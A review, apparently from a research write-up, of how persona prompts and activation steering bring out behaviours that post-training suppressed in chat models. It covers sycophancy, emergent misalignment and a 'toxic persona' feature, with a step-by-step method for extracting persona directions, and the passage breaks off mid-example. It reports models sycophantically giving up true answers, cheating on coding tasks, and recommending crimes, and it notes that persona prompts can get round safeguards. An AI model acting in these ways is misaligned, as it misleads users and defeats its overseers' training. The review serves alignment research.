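# Eliciting Trained-Away Model Behaviours with Persona Prompts and Activation Steering

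## What are suppressed behaviours, personas and activation directions?

Persona prompting and activation steering are two ways to make a chat model show behaviour that its training has discouraged. A persona prompt tells the model to act as some character, such as a flatterer. In activation steering, a researcher changes the numbers that the model computes while it writes, so that its output becomes more or less flattering. The researcher can combine the two methods by using the numbers recorded while the model plays a flatterer to work out what change to make.

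Sycophancy is a useful example to start with. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, define it as praising or agreeing with a user too much, usually in ways that make the answer less truthful. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, presented Meta's Llama 2 with the opinion that people should eat only dessert. When steered towards sycophancy, the model called this a great idea and added that it saves on cooking and washing up. When steered away from sycophancy, it declined to recommend the diet because of the sugar and fat.

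*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) lists several kinds of sycophancy, including giving slanted feedback, backing down from an answer when the user merely asks "are you sure?", giving answers that follow a stated opinion, and repeating the user's mistakes. Its experiments concern one narrow kind, in which a model gives up a correct, checkable answer to match a false opinion.

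### From text predictor to Assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and believes. A base model therefore learns to write a great many characters, or personas. These include flatterers, liars and villains, because people have written about them at length.

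Post-training is the second stage, in which developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters until the Assistant's turns are more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning (training by reward) based on human feedback, and training against a written specification. This produces the Assistant persona, the helpful character that the model plays by default. A persona prompt is an instruction to play a different character, usually placed in the system prompt (the block of instructions ahead of the conversation).

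Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters a model can already play, and leaves the others in place. They are unsure how complete this account is. They also note that current tools may detect what a model carried over from pretraining more easily than what it learned later, which would bias the evidence in favour of their view. Lu and colleagues reach a compatible view from measurements, finding that post-training moves a model into one region of "persona space" but "only loosely tethers" it there.

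A suppressed behaviour is one that a model can still produce but that post-training has made rare or absent in normal use. Sycophancy only partly fits this definition, because post-training can also encourage it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards responses that people rate highly, and people may rate agreement highly. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 300 philosophical questions, each with a user's opinion and two possible answers. Google's Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B 84%, where chance would give 50%. Praising an all-dessert diet is a better example of a suppressed behaviour than Qwen's deference on philosophy, which is hardly suppressed.

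### Activations and directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses 1,600 numbers per token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes its input from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output back to that total (Elhage et al., 2021, Transformer Circuits Thread).

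h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + the layer's output

After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Persona research mostly deals with the values of h at each layer and token, which are called activations. Steering is possible because each layer adds to the total. If a researcher adds a vector at a middle layer, the later layers process it just as they would a contribution from an earlier layer.

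Each activation h is a list of 1,600 numbers (many more in large models), so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Saying that sycophancy corresponds to a direction in this space, given by a vector v of length one, can mean two things. It can mean that we can detect sycophancy using v, because the projection h · v (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) is higher for sycophantic responses than for others. It can also mean that we can control sycophancy using v, because adding a positive multiple of v to the activations makes the responses more sycophantic.

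A direction can accurately detect a concept in a model's activations without affecting the model's behaviour, so accuracy alone shows only a correlation, and testing for an effect requires steering. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to find a direction for how desirable a situation is. The direction from logistic regression classified the test cases most accurately, but steering along it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The "difference in means" direction, found by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's, did well at both classification and steering.

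The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts in general behave like this, but researchers dispute how far it holds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version, in which every feature has its own clean and universal direction, almost certainly false, but finds plenty of evidence that a straight line approximates some features well over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a particular model, place inside it, definition of the feature and set of test data.

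Baez and colleagues show why those conditions matter. They collected conversations in which a model either gave in to a user's pushback or held its position, separately for false factual claims and for opinions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on activations, on one kind and tested it on the other. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random sycophantic case above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the kind they had not seen, the probes scored 0.87 and 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B but only 0.70 and 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B, though the Llama probes did well on the kind they were trained on. The cosine similarity between the steering vectors for the two kinds, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. So Gemma has something like a single sycophancy direction and Llama has at least two, unless some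 leftover difference between the datasets explains the gap, a possibility that Baez and colleagues leave open.

### Four cases that look alike from outside

Suppose a tester puts a hundred false opinions to a chat model and it agrees with none of them. The model may never have learned to flatter. Training may have erased the behaviour. The model may still flatter, only too seldom for a hundred tries to show it. Or the internal pattern that goes with flattery may still be present without reaching the output. Further observations can separate these, at least in the ideal case:

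| Case | Many more samples | Activations | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Nothing, in this or any earlier version | No signal | No faster than in a model new to the behaviour |
| Erased | Nothing now, though an earlier version showed it | No signal | No faster than in a model new to the behaviour |
| Produced rarely | A low but real rate | Signal when the behaviour occurs | Quickly becomes common |
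| Represented, not expressed | Nothing | Signal present | Returns quickly |

Researchers cannot tell from the finished model alone whether a behaviour was completely erased or never learned. They also need an earlier version, ideally the base model.

Whether a rare behaviour shows up in testing depends mostly on how many responses are sampled. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses will not appear in about 99 of every 100 batches of 100 responses. Token probabilities can help when more sampling is impractical. Zou and colleagues asked a model to play a student with a D− whose teacher has lost the gradebook and asks the class for their grades. The model gave its true grade, but the probabilities at the grade token were 39.8% for D, 37.3% for C, 11.6% for B and 11.3% for A. The model would therefore answer honestly every time if it always output the most likely token, but would claim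 a better grade in about six out of ten runs if it sampled from those probabilities.

It is harder to tell whether a behaviour has been erased or only hidden, and the best evidence comes from research on unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget particular facts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning: the model stops giving the information, its internal trace of the information weakens, or the information is gone from both its outputs and its internals. According to the paper, most current methods that adjust a model's weights reach only the first level. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning brought back much of what models had supposedly unlearned, in most cases even when the new training data was harmless. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret edited out of a small test model came back after one training step on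 the secret itself, and a probe could read it perfectly even before that step. Fifty steps of training that did not involve the secret left it hidden, so whether it returns depends on the kind of retraining. The speed of relearning also needs to be compared with a baseline, since any network will eventually learn a string it is trained on.

These experiments are about facts, and character traits are less clearly defined. A model that had never flattered anyone could perhaps work out how to do it from what it has learned about praise and agreement. Sycophancy under a persona prompt therefore shows little more than that the model can be sycophantic when instructed. It doesn't show how sycophantic the model would be without the instruction.

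Evidence that a model represents a behaviour it does not express comes from its activations. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tested whether sycophantic models fail to detect a user's error or detect it and agree anyway. In twelve open-weight models, the same few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carried a signal for "this statement is wrong", both when the model judged a bare claim and when a user pressed it to agree. Switching off those heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed (70% against 69%). Sycophancy fell tenfold in one Llama model after Meta gave it new post-training, but the heads kept their role.

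What survived the new training is open to argument. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* objects that Pandey found the heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, so they probably track truth and not the pull of the user's opinion. If so, a signal that marks errors survived, but this doesn't show that a tendency to flatter did too. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracked, layer by layer, whether a model leaned towards the right answer or the user's wrong one. The lean towards the user appeared around layers 16 to 19, and with an opinion in the prompt the model never formed a strong preference for the right answer. The two results can both hold, since a signal that marks an error may not affect the choice of answer. A claim that the model "still represents" something therefore needs to specify whether that is the error or the tendency to flatter.

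### The method and where it came from

In outline, the researcher gives the model a persona prompt that asks for the trait, puts a set of questions to it and records the activations as it answers. The same questions go to the model under a prompt that discourages the trait. Subtracting the second average from the first yields the persona direction, v. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes:

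h′ = h + αv

The steering coefficient α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers away from the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) restates the version that most later work follows, which uses five pairs of prompts and twenty questions to produce 200 responses.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference as a model continued the words "I hate you because", and the continuation became a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

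Later that year, Zou and colleagues introduced the term "representation engineering" for the wider programme of reading and controlling such internal patterns. They instructed a model to be honest or dishonest, which is similar to giving it a persona prompt, and extracted a direction from the contrast. This direction separated new examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy, and adding or subtracting it could make the model tell the truth or lie.

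Contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery and colleagues, replaced the single pair with hundreds and averaged the differences to reduce noise. They tested seven behaviours, mainly on Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through post-training. Sycophancy was one of the harder ones to steer. On multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 unsteered, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added, so adding the vector slightly lowered sycophancy instead of raising it.

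In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated the procedure and called the resulting directions persona vectors. Marks and colleagues report that there were directions for "evil", sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate, and that each could induce its trait and shifted in response to both prompts and training data. Lu and colleagues then extended the approach to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Kelkar and colleagues used a few of those role vectors, such as the one for a skeptic, to reduce sycophancy. On average, the role vectors achieved 68% of the effect of a purpose-built vector in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, though their directions were almost unrelated to that vector's.

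Panickssery and colleagues give the main reason for deliberately eliciting behaviours that developers have worked to remove. Safety training makes particular bad outputs less likely, but unusual inputs can still produce them, and searching for those inputs is slow. Steering avoids that search. They reason that a behaviour steering triggers easily may also occur in deployment, and that if small internal changes failed to trigger it, this would be stronger reassurance than ordinary testing gives. The first inference seems weak, because strong enough steering might produce behaviour that no real conversation would.

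Activation directions also have practical uses. Reward-based training has little to work on when a behaviour almost never appears in a model's samples, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use steering to make it appear more often. Projecting a model's activations onto a direction can also help measure a behaviour. Lu and colleagues followed conversations in which a model drifted away from the Assistant persona and could see the drift in the activations. Subtracting the vector can suppress the behaviour. Baez and colleagues subtracted one combined sycophancy vector in Llama and reduced the rate of caving in to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions. With a separate vector for each kind, they reached 9% and 7%.

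## Why does a persona prompt bring out what training pushed down?

A persona prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model must already have been capable of whatever behaviour the prompt brings out. It is less clear how post-training suppressed that behaviour. It may have made one character the default and left the others, including villains, more or less intact. Or it may have taught the model to refuse certain requests, and a persona prompt works because a request framed as fiction differs too much from the ones the model learned to refuse. Either explanation would account for a polite model that turns nasty when asked to play a villain.

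### Emergent misalignment

Some of the best evidence that malicious behaviour survives post-training comes from experiments without a persona prompt. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with replies whose code contained security holes. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

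Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with ordinary bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. Wrong answers in any field produced broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. One copy, fine-tuned only on bad advice about car maintenance, answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The misalignment score was the share of responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, across 44 prompts of this kind.

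Bad car maintenance tips don't mention bank robbery, so the model's malice must have come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining. However, GPT-4o wrote the tips under an instruction to be wrong, and thousands of such answers might carry traces of a misbehaving character, which the new model could copy. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model received only a score for each of its own answers, with higher scores for wrong ones, and it again became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something the model already represented. The written reasoning also supports this. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while the models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned other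 characters, such as a "bad boy" persona.

The misalignment was also quick to remove. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, even though the original fine-tuning had not involved health. The fine-tuning seems to have switched the model to a way of behaving it already had, rather than building a new one. Still, 6,000 bad examples is a fair amount of training and may have taught the model something new. A proper test would need a baseline model whose pretraining text contained no villains, which is hardly practical.

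### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues next looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that direction in the activation, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers call the dictionary entries features. To use difference in means, a researcher has to choose a trait in advance and collect examples of it, whereas the autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels. Here it learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data.

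Wang and colleagues ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and selected the ten that most increased malicious answers, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of responses became incoherent. All ten could also reduce misalignment when subtracted from the fine-tuned models. They interpreted the features only after these tests, by reading the pretraining passages that activated each one.

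The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Activating it directly made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, without any fine-tuning or persona prompt. The feature also responds strongly to prompts that assign the model a persona to get round its safeguards, and narrow fine-tuning activates it too. Together, these findings are good evidence that a persona prompt can reactivate a character that pretraining left in the model.

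Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, sarcastic characters in fan fiction and scathing reviews. Steering with the toxic persona led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models seem to have mixed several bad characters, in proportions that depended on the training data. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active.

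In every field that Wang and colleagues examined, the average strength of the toxic persona feature also rose more in the models that became misaligned than in those that didn't, with no overlap between the two groups. The feature gave early warning too, because it was already clearly stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature was also stronger in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the 44 prompts but was more deceptive in other tests.

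The separation is clean partly because Wang and colleagues chose the feature for its rise in misaligned models. They also knew what misbehaviour to look for and compared models that differed only by a short fine-tuning run. And because the dictionary came from pretraining text, the search was more likely to find features with a meaning in that text than features created by post-training. The results therefore show that a character from pretraining is enough to cause the misbehaviour, but other mechanisms could contribute too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already found in 2024 that unwanted content can persist in a model's hidden layers behind a safe answer.

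### A map of personas

Unlike Wang and colleagues, who started from misbehaviour and arrived at characters, Lu and colleagues started by mapping the characters a model can play, good and bad, to see where its default character lies among them. With the help of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 275 roles and five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role from each model. The questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, invite different answers from different characters.

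A judge model rated how fully each response took on the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations over the responses that took it on, averaging full and partial performances separately, which gave them between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. To find the main differences among these vectors, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the variation among roles, which is few for a space with thousands of dimensions.

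The first direction came out much the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues compared how the roles lined up along it, and the correlation between any two models was above 0.92. These are some of the roles nearest its two ends:

| Model | Assistant-like end | Opposite end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, trickster, bard |
| Qwen 3 32B | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | bohemian, wanderer, trickster |
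| Llama 3.3 70B | interpreter, tutor, evaluator | ghost, hermit, wraith |

The default Assistant persona is extreme along this direction but not along the next nine. On a scale where the two most extreme roles in each direction mark 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the Assistant-like end of this direction and at least 0.27 from either end of the other nine.

This main axis depends partly on which roles were on the list. The list had many ghosts and tricksters, so the analysis was likely to separate them from the consultants. But when Lu and colleagues repeated the work with 240 traits instead of roles, they found a similar split, with conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. The role directions account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the conversation.

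Lu and colleagues then defined the axis more directly, as the average default activation minus the average of the role vectors, and called it the Assistant Axis. Steering along it affects how completely a model takes on a role. They told Qwen 3 to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it replied that it was a language model developed at Alibaba, but when steered away from the Assistant, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose whatever the role.

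At least part of this structure predates post-training. Lu and colleagues fed the chat model's responses to the base version of Gemma and found nearly the same main directions in its activations. This shows only that the base model can tell the characters apart when it reads them. To test what base models write, they took the Assistant Axis from two chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. This means the axis already represented something like a helpful professional before post-training introduced the Assistant.

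*Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that probes could read emotional content from base models as accurately as from their post-trained versions, though post-training had rearranged how the models encode it. The paper presents this as direct support for the persona selection view of Marks and colleagues, but it would be weak support, because a model could keep all its representations of emotions and characters while also learning to refuse.

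### Drifting out of character

A model can also leave the Assistant persona without being asked to. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of the three chat models, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The chat models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three chat models, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

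The drift came mainly from emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model in its usual character. Lu and colleagues could use the meaning of the latest user message alone to predict much of the variation in the next response's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but little of the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). So a model's persona depends heavily on what the user has just said, though the earlier conversation shapes that message. A persona prompt deliberately causes a stronger form of the same drift.

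Lu and colleagues then tested whether a model that has moved away from the Assistant is more likely to do harm. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless opening questions to get 2,750 first turns, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first response lay from the Assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers in the second turn, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. When the first response was at the Assistant end, the second was very rarely harmful.

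Distance from the Assistant accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the harmful-answer rate, based on the squares of those correlations. The choice of character accounts for some of the rest. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. The axis runs from businesslike to theatrical, with both good and bad characters towards the theatrical end, so distance alone doesn't determine how a model will behave. Lu and colleagues interpret distance as making harmful traits possible. Their remedy, activation capping, stops a model's activations from moving too far from the Assistant end.

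The choice of roles may also explain part of the correlation between distance and harm, because villains may be more common among the listed roles that are far from the Assistant. Comparing many pairs of roles that are equally far from the Assistant but differ morally, such as angel and demon, would show how much distance contributes by itself.

### Asking for a trait or naming a character

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of different persona prompts. To find out whether a model organises personality traits as people do, they needed directions for several hundred traits, including unpleasant ones. They took the traits from an online quiz in which volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave.

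For each scale, a language model wrote ten situations in which people at the two ends would act differently, and a second model checked that the situations didn't reveal the trait. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then described what it would do in each situation. The system prompt asked for one end of the scale by naming the trait, a fictional character whom the volunteers had rated near that end, or both. Each of these three methods produced 150 responses for each end of each scale. A judge model scored the responses from 0 to 100, and an end counted as usable if at least ten of its 150 responses scored within 30 points of it.

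Of the 402 scales, 54 were morally loaded, meaning that one end (the harmful end) was ethically worse than the other.

| System prompt names | Scales with both ends usable (of 402) | Loaded scales with too few harmful examples (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 255 | 18 |
| Character only | 310 | 5 |
| Character and trait | 385 | 0 |

On a third of the loaded scales, the model failed to reach even the low threshold of 10 responses out of 150 (about 7%), although the system prompt explicitly told it to show the trait. It reached the threshold once the prompt also gave it a character. The model could evidently produce the behaviour all along, so an instruction that named only the trait was a poor test of whether it could. A tester who relied on such instructions would have recorded 18 harmful traits as nearly absent.

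Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to alignment training, which they say makes the model decline to act out the harmful end of a scale. I am less sure of this because of the figures for all 402 scales.

Prompts that named only the trait failed on 147 scales, only 18 of them at a harmful end. Even if every other loaded scale failed at its harmless end, at least 93 of the 348 scales with no such moral difference between their ends also failed, which is more than a quarter. Naming a character as well as the trait fixed most of these too, leaving only 17 failures. A well-known character may therefore help partly because it is a clearer instruction than an adjective, particularly for a small model. Because a scale drops out when either end fails, harmful ends may still have failed more often than ordinary ones.

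The counts don't distinguish refusals from half-hearted performances, and only refusals would point clearly to post-training. Geng and colleagues also didn't test a base model. If the base version of Qwen had the same trouble with bare trait words, post-training could hardly be the cause. The judge was imperfect too, since in a sample of 100 responses, human annotators saw the intended trait in 79% of those it kept. The results all come from one model with seven billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different in other models.

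A name may be so effective because it calls up a whole bundle of related traits. Geng and colleagues' main result was a correlation of 0.765, across every pair of traits, between how similar the two traits' directions were in the model and how strongly the volunteers' ratings of them went together. Traits that people tend to see in the same characters therefore tend to have similar directions. Directions for the same trait were also similar when extracted from different pairs of characters, which suggests that they don't merely reflect particular characters. Their median similarity was 0.595, against 0.003 for directions belonging to different traits.

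### One character among many, or a learned refusal?

In Marks and colleagues' persona selection view, training a model on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious than careful and honest, so training on such code strengthens malicious characters in general.

If this account is right, training on the same insecure code should do less damage when the user asks for it, because writing it is then a sign of obedience rather than malice. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts does prevent the broad misalignment. They call this inoculation prompting. On this view, a persona prompt would work similarly, by giving the model strong evidence that someone other than the Assistant is speaking.

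The experiments at OpenAI also count against an explanation based on refusals alone. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This model started with a misalignment score of 7%, because of bad behaviour in a few narrow areas, and became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. The fine-tuning had no trained refusals to remove, so something else must have kept the model's general conduct decent beforehand. The Assistant persona is the obvious candidate. But with reinforcement learning, the helpful-only models became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained ones, so safety training offered some protection in that setting.

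Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models harmful personas and steered them back towards the Assistant. Harmful answers became much rarer, but refusals increased only slightly. The models mostly still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, such as organising a boycott instead of damaging property. If post-training had only taught models to refuse, steering them towards their trained default should have produced mainly refusals.

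Other observations fit the refusal account better. Marks and colleagues cite work that found features specific to post-trained models, some of them related to refusal, although in one analysis these made up less than 1% of all features. They also report that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to continue a document of instructions for making a biological weapon, it always changes the subject, even though the document contains no user and no Assistant. Selecting a well-behaved Assistant wouldn't obviously have this effect on text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

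In a milder example, the text describes a coin toss that will decide whether the model gets a task it tends to choose or a harmful one it tends to avoid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the text with the result leading to its preferred task in 88% of cases and with the other result in 1%. Across many versions of this test, its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues suggest that traits of the Assistant may affect everything a model writes. They also consider a "content filter", a mechanism from post-training that screens the output whichever character is speaking.

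A filter of that kind would work against persona prompts because it would also apply to a villain's words. A fictional frame can succeed only if the refusal depends at least partly on how the request looks. It would make sense for models to have both filters for a few kinds of extremely dangerous content and a default character that governs the rest. If so, persona prompts should bring out flattery or cruelty much more easily than the most dangerous instructions. Geng and colleagues' results are compatible with this, but they tested personality traits, not whether persona prompts can bring out dangerous instructions.

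The two explanations may also overlap. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The denials would look the same from outside, but in the second case the model has learned when to change character. Some refusals might work like this, and a persona prompt might succeed by overriding the switch.

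Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If post-training simply selected a character, one might expect those changes to show up everywhere. The finding also contrasts with emergent misalignment, where narrow training has broad effects. One possible reason for the difference is that the model already predicts good answers from the Assistant, so more of them change little, while a few malicious answers are unexpected and change its picture of the Assistant a lot. Whatever the reason, a trait that developers have trained away in ordinary conversations may never have changed in unusual ones, such as those a persona prompt creates.

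*Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines three alignment techniques using the persona selection view. Its answers depend on how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. A reader replying to the forum copy of Marks and colleagues' work called the effect of more reinforcement learning an especially important question, because it could come to outweigh pretraining. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could do so later. Most of the models in the experiments above date from 2024. Newer models have had more opportunity to learn behaviour that belongs to no character in the pretraining text, and a persona prompt might not bring out such behaviour at all.

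## How is a persona direction extracted and applied?

To turn a persona prompt into a direction, a researcher collects two sets of responses from the same model. The sets should differ in the trait and as little else as possible. The calculation itself is a subtraction, so the direction's quality depends mainly on how the researcher builds the sets. The steps below use sycophancy as an example and follow the procedure that Chen and colleagues automated, as described in later papers.

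### Producing the two sets of responses

The researcher starts with a short description of the trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reuses Chen and colleagues' description of a sycophantic response, which covers excessive agreement, praise and validation, and shifting an opinion towards the user's even if the answer becomes less accurate. The wording matters because a language model usually writes everything else from it. In Lu and colleagues' version, the model takes the trait's name and description and writes five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide for the judge model. If the description covered only flattery about opinions, the direction might miss giving in to the user on facts, because Baez and colleagues found that the directions for these two behaviours are almost unrelated in Llama.

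One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its absence or its opposite. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) studied how steering changes a tutoring system's answers and grades. One of its sycophancy prompts told the model to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear, even if that made its answers somewhat less accurate, while the opposing prompts asked for candour. Any single prompt has quirks of wording that would end up in the direction, and using five dilutes them. Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) extracted directions for Llama 3 8B using prompts from several models, and prompts from the larger models gave only slightly better results on a personality benchmark.

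The chat model then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt, so the subject matter stays the same. In their template, Lu and colleagues ask for questions that let the trait appear without requesting it. For sycophancy, a user might present a weak business plan and ask for an opinion. If the user simply asked for compliments, the model would give them under either prompt, and there would be little difference to extract.

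Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, give one of the fullest recent accounts of the procedure. They wanted to know whether documents about a fictional character can link two unrelated behaviours in a model trained on them, so some of their directions are for harmless quirks, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, extracted a direction for altruism and tested it in economic games, including one where the model decides how much of $100 to give away. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deception. Nearly everyone uses five prompts per side, but the other quantities vary:

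| Study | What the prompts ask for | Prompts per side | Questions | Responses per side, before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak | 50 behaviours of many kinds | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Geng and colleagues | Either end of a trait scale | 5 | 10 | 150 |
| Sun and Zhang | Altruism | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Hahm and colleagues | Quirks of fictional characters | 5 | 20 | 500 |
| Lu and colleagues | 275 roles | 5 | 240 | 1,200 |

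Some responses won't follow the prompt, so a judge model scores each one. In Angell and colleagues' version, the judge is given the question and the response but not the system prompt. It scores the response's sycophancy from 0 to 100 or marks it as a refusal. A second judge prompt covers coherence, where 0 means the text isn't valid English, 50 means a confused or rambling answer, and 100 means a fully coherent one. Factual errors don't lower the coherence score, because the filter would then remove many of the flattering falsehoods it is meant to keep. Responses to the sycophantic prompts are kept if they score at least 50 for sycophancy, and responses to the neutral prompts are kept if they score below 50. Both must also score at least 50 for coherence.

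### The subtraction, with numbers

The researcher runs each remaining response back through the model and records the activations at every layer. Averaging them over the T tokens of the response, leaving out the prompt and the question, gives one vector per response at each layer:

a = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Because this average comes first, a long response counts no more than a short one. The persona direction at that layer is the difference in means:

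v = (mean of a over the sycophantic responses) − (mean of a over the neutral responses)

*SYNC* (2026) gives a reason for each step. A persona is spread across the whole response, so averaging over its tokens summarises the persona better than using a single position would. Two responses to the same question share its subject matter, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they have in common.

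The cancellation works only if both sides cover the questions equally. Suppose half the questions are about poems and half about tax, and the judge removes most of the sycophantic answers about tax. The sycophantic average then comes mostly from answers about poems, while the neutral average comes from answers about both subjects, so v partly encodes poetry. Sun and Zhang avoid this by keeping a pair of responses only when both pass the filter. Hahm and colleagues filter each side separately, which keeps more responses but can leave the two sides covering the questions unequally.

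Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the averages at one layer are:

sycophantic mean = (2, 1, 0.5)

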